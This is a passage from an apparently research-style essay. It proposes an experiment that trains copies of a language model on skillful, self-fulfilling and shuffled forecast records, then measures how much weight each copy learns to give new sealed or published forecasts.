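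Li and colleagues found something similar with direct changes to the game. On a scale where predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, nine of 11 models scored below −0.3 in the main setting. They shifted their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. A model that overreacts like this could attribute a large effect to a forecast that nobody read.

### The missing experiment

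Games could also supply training data for an experiment on successor models. Researchers would train copies of one model on different forecast records, then measure how much each copy relies on new forecasts from the same source. The records would need to match in number of events, writing style and mix of 90% and 10% forecasts.

In the skillful record, events given 90% have an 82% chance, events given 10% have an 18% chance, and nobody reads the forecasts. In the self-fulfilling record, every event would have an even chance without a forecast. The forecaster assigns 90% and 10% at random, and readers move the chances to 82% and 18%. The shuffled record is the skillful one with its outcomes reassigned at random. It shows how much trust comes merely from reading a lot of forecasts.

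Researchers could measure trust as a weight, much as Pradhan and Goley did, with 0 for ignoring the forecast and 1 for adopting it. For a model that would otherwise answer 50%, the correct results are:

| Training record | 90% forecasts that came true | Brier score | Correct weight on a new sealed forecast | Correct weight on a new published forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skillful | 82% | 0.154 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
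| Self-fulfilling | 82% | 0.154 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled | 50% | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

If the records contained only forecasts and outcomes, the skillful and self-fulfilling records would look the same, and no model could learn to treat them differently. A copy that learned well from the self-fulfilling record would give new sealed forecasts a weight of 0.8, so after a 90% forecast it would answer 82% for an event with an even chance. This version of the test would measure how strongly a model learns to trust forecasts from a record.

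Another version would add documents showing where the success came from. Some would describe who had read each forecast and what they did, and others would report how sealed forecasts turned out. A careful successor should give sealed forecasts from the self-fulfilling source a weight near 0 and still give those from the skillful source 0.8. If it gave both 0.8, it would have failed to use the added evidence.

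The researchers should put forecasts and outcomes in separate documents for some copies and side by side for others, because the tag experiments found that layout affects what a model stores. They should also repeat the training with new events and names, since a single pair of models could differ by chance. Fine-tuning would make these experiments affordable, but the results might not carry over to pretraining, where forecasts are a tiny share of the text.

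Finally, the researchers could train every copy on a fresh set of sealed questions with real outcomes and measure the weights again. If the misplaced trust disappeared, developers could correct it after pretraining with little additional training. If it persisted, they would have to fix the forecast records before training a successor on them.
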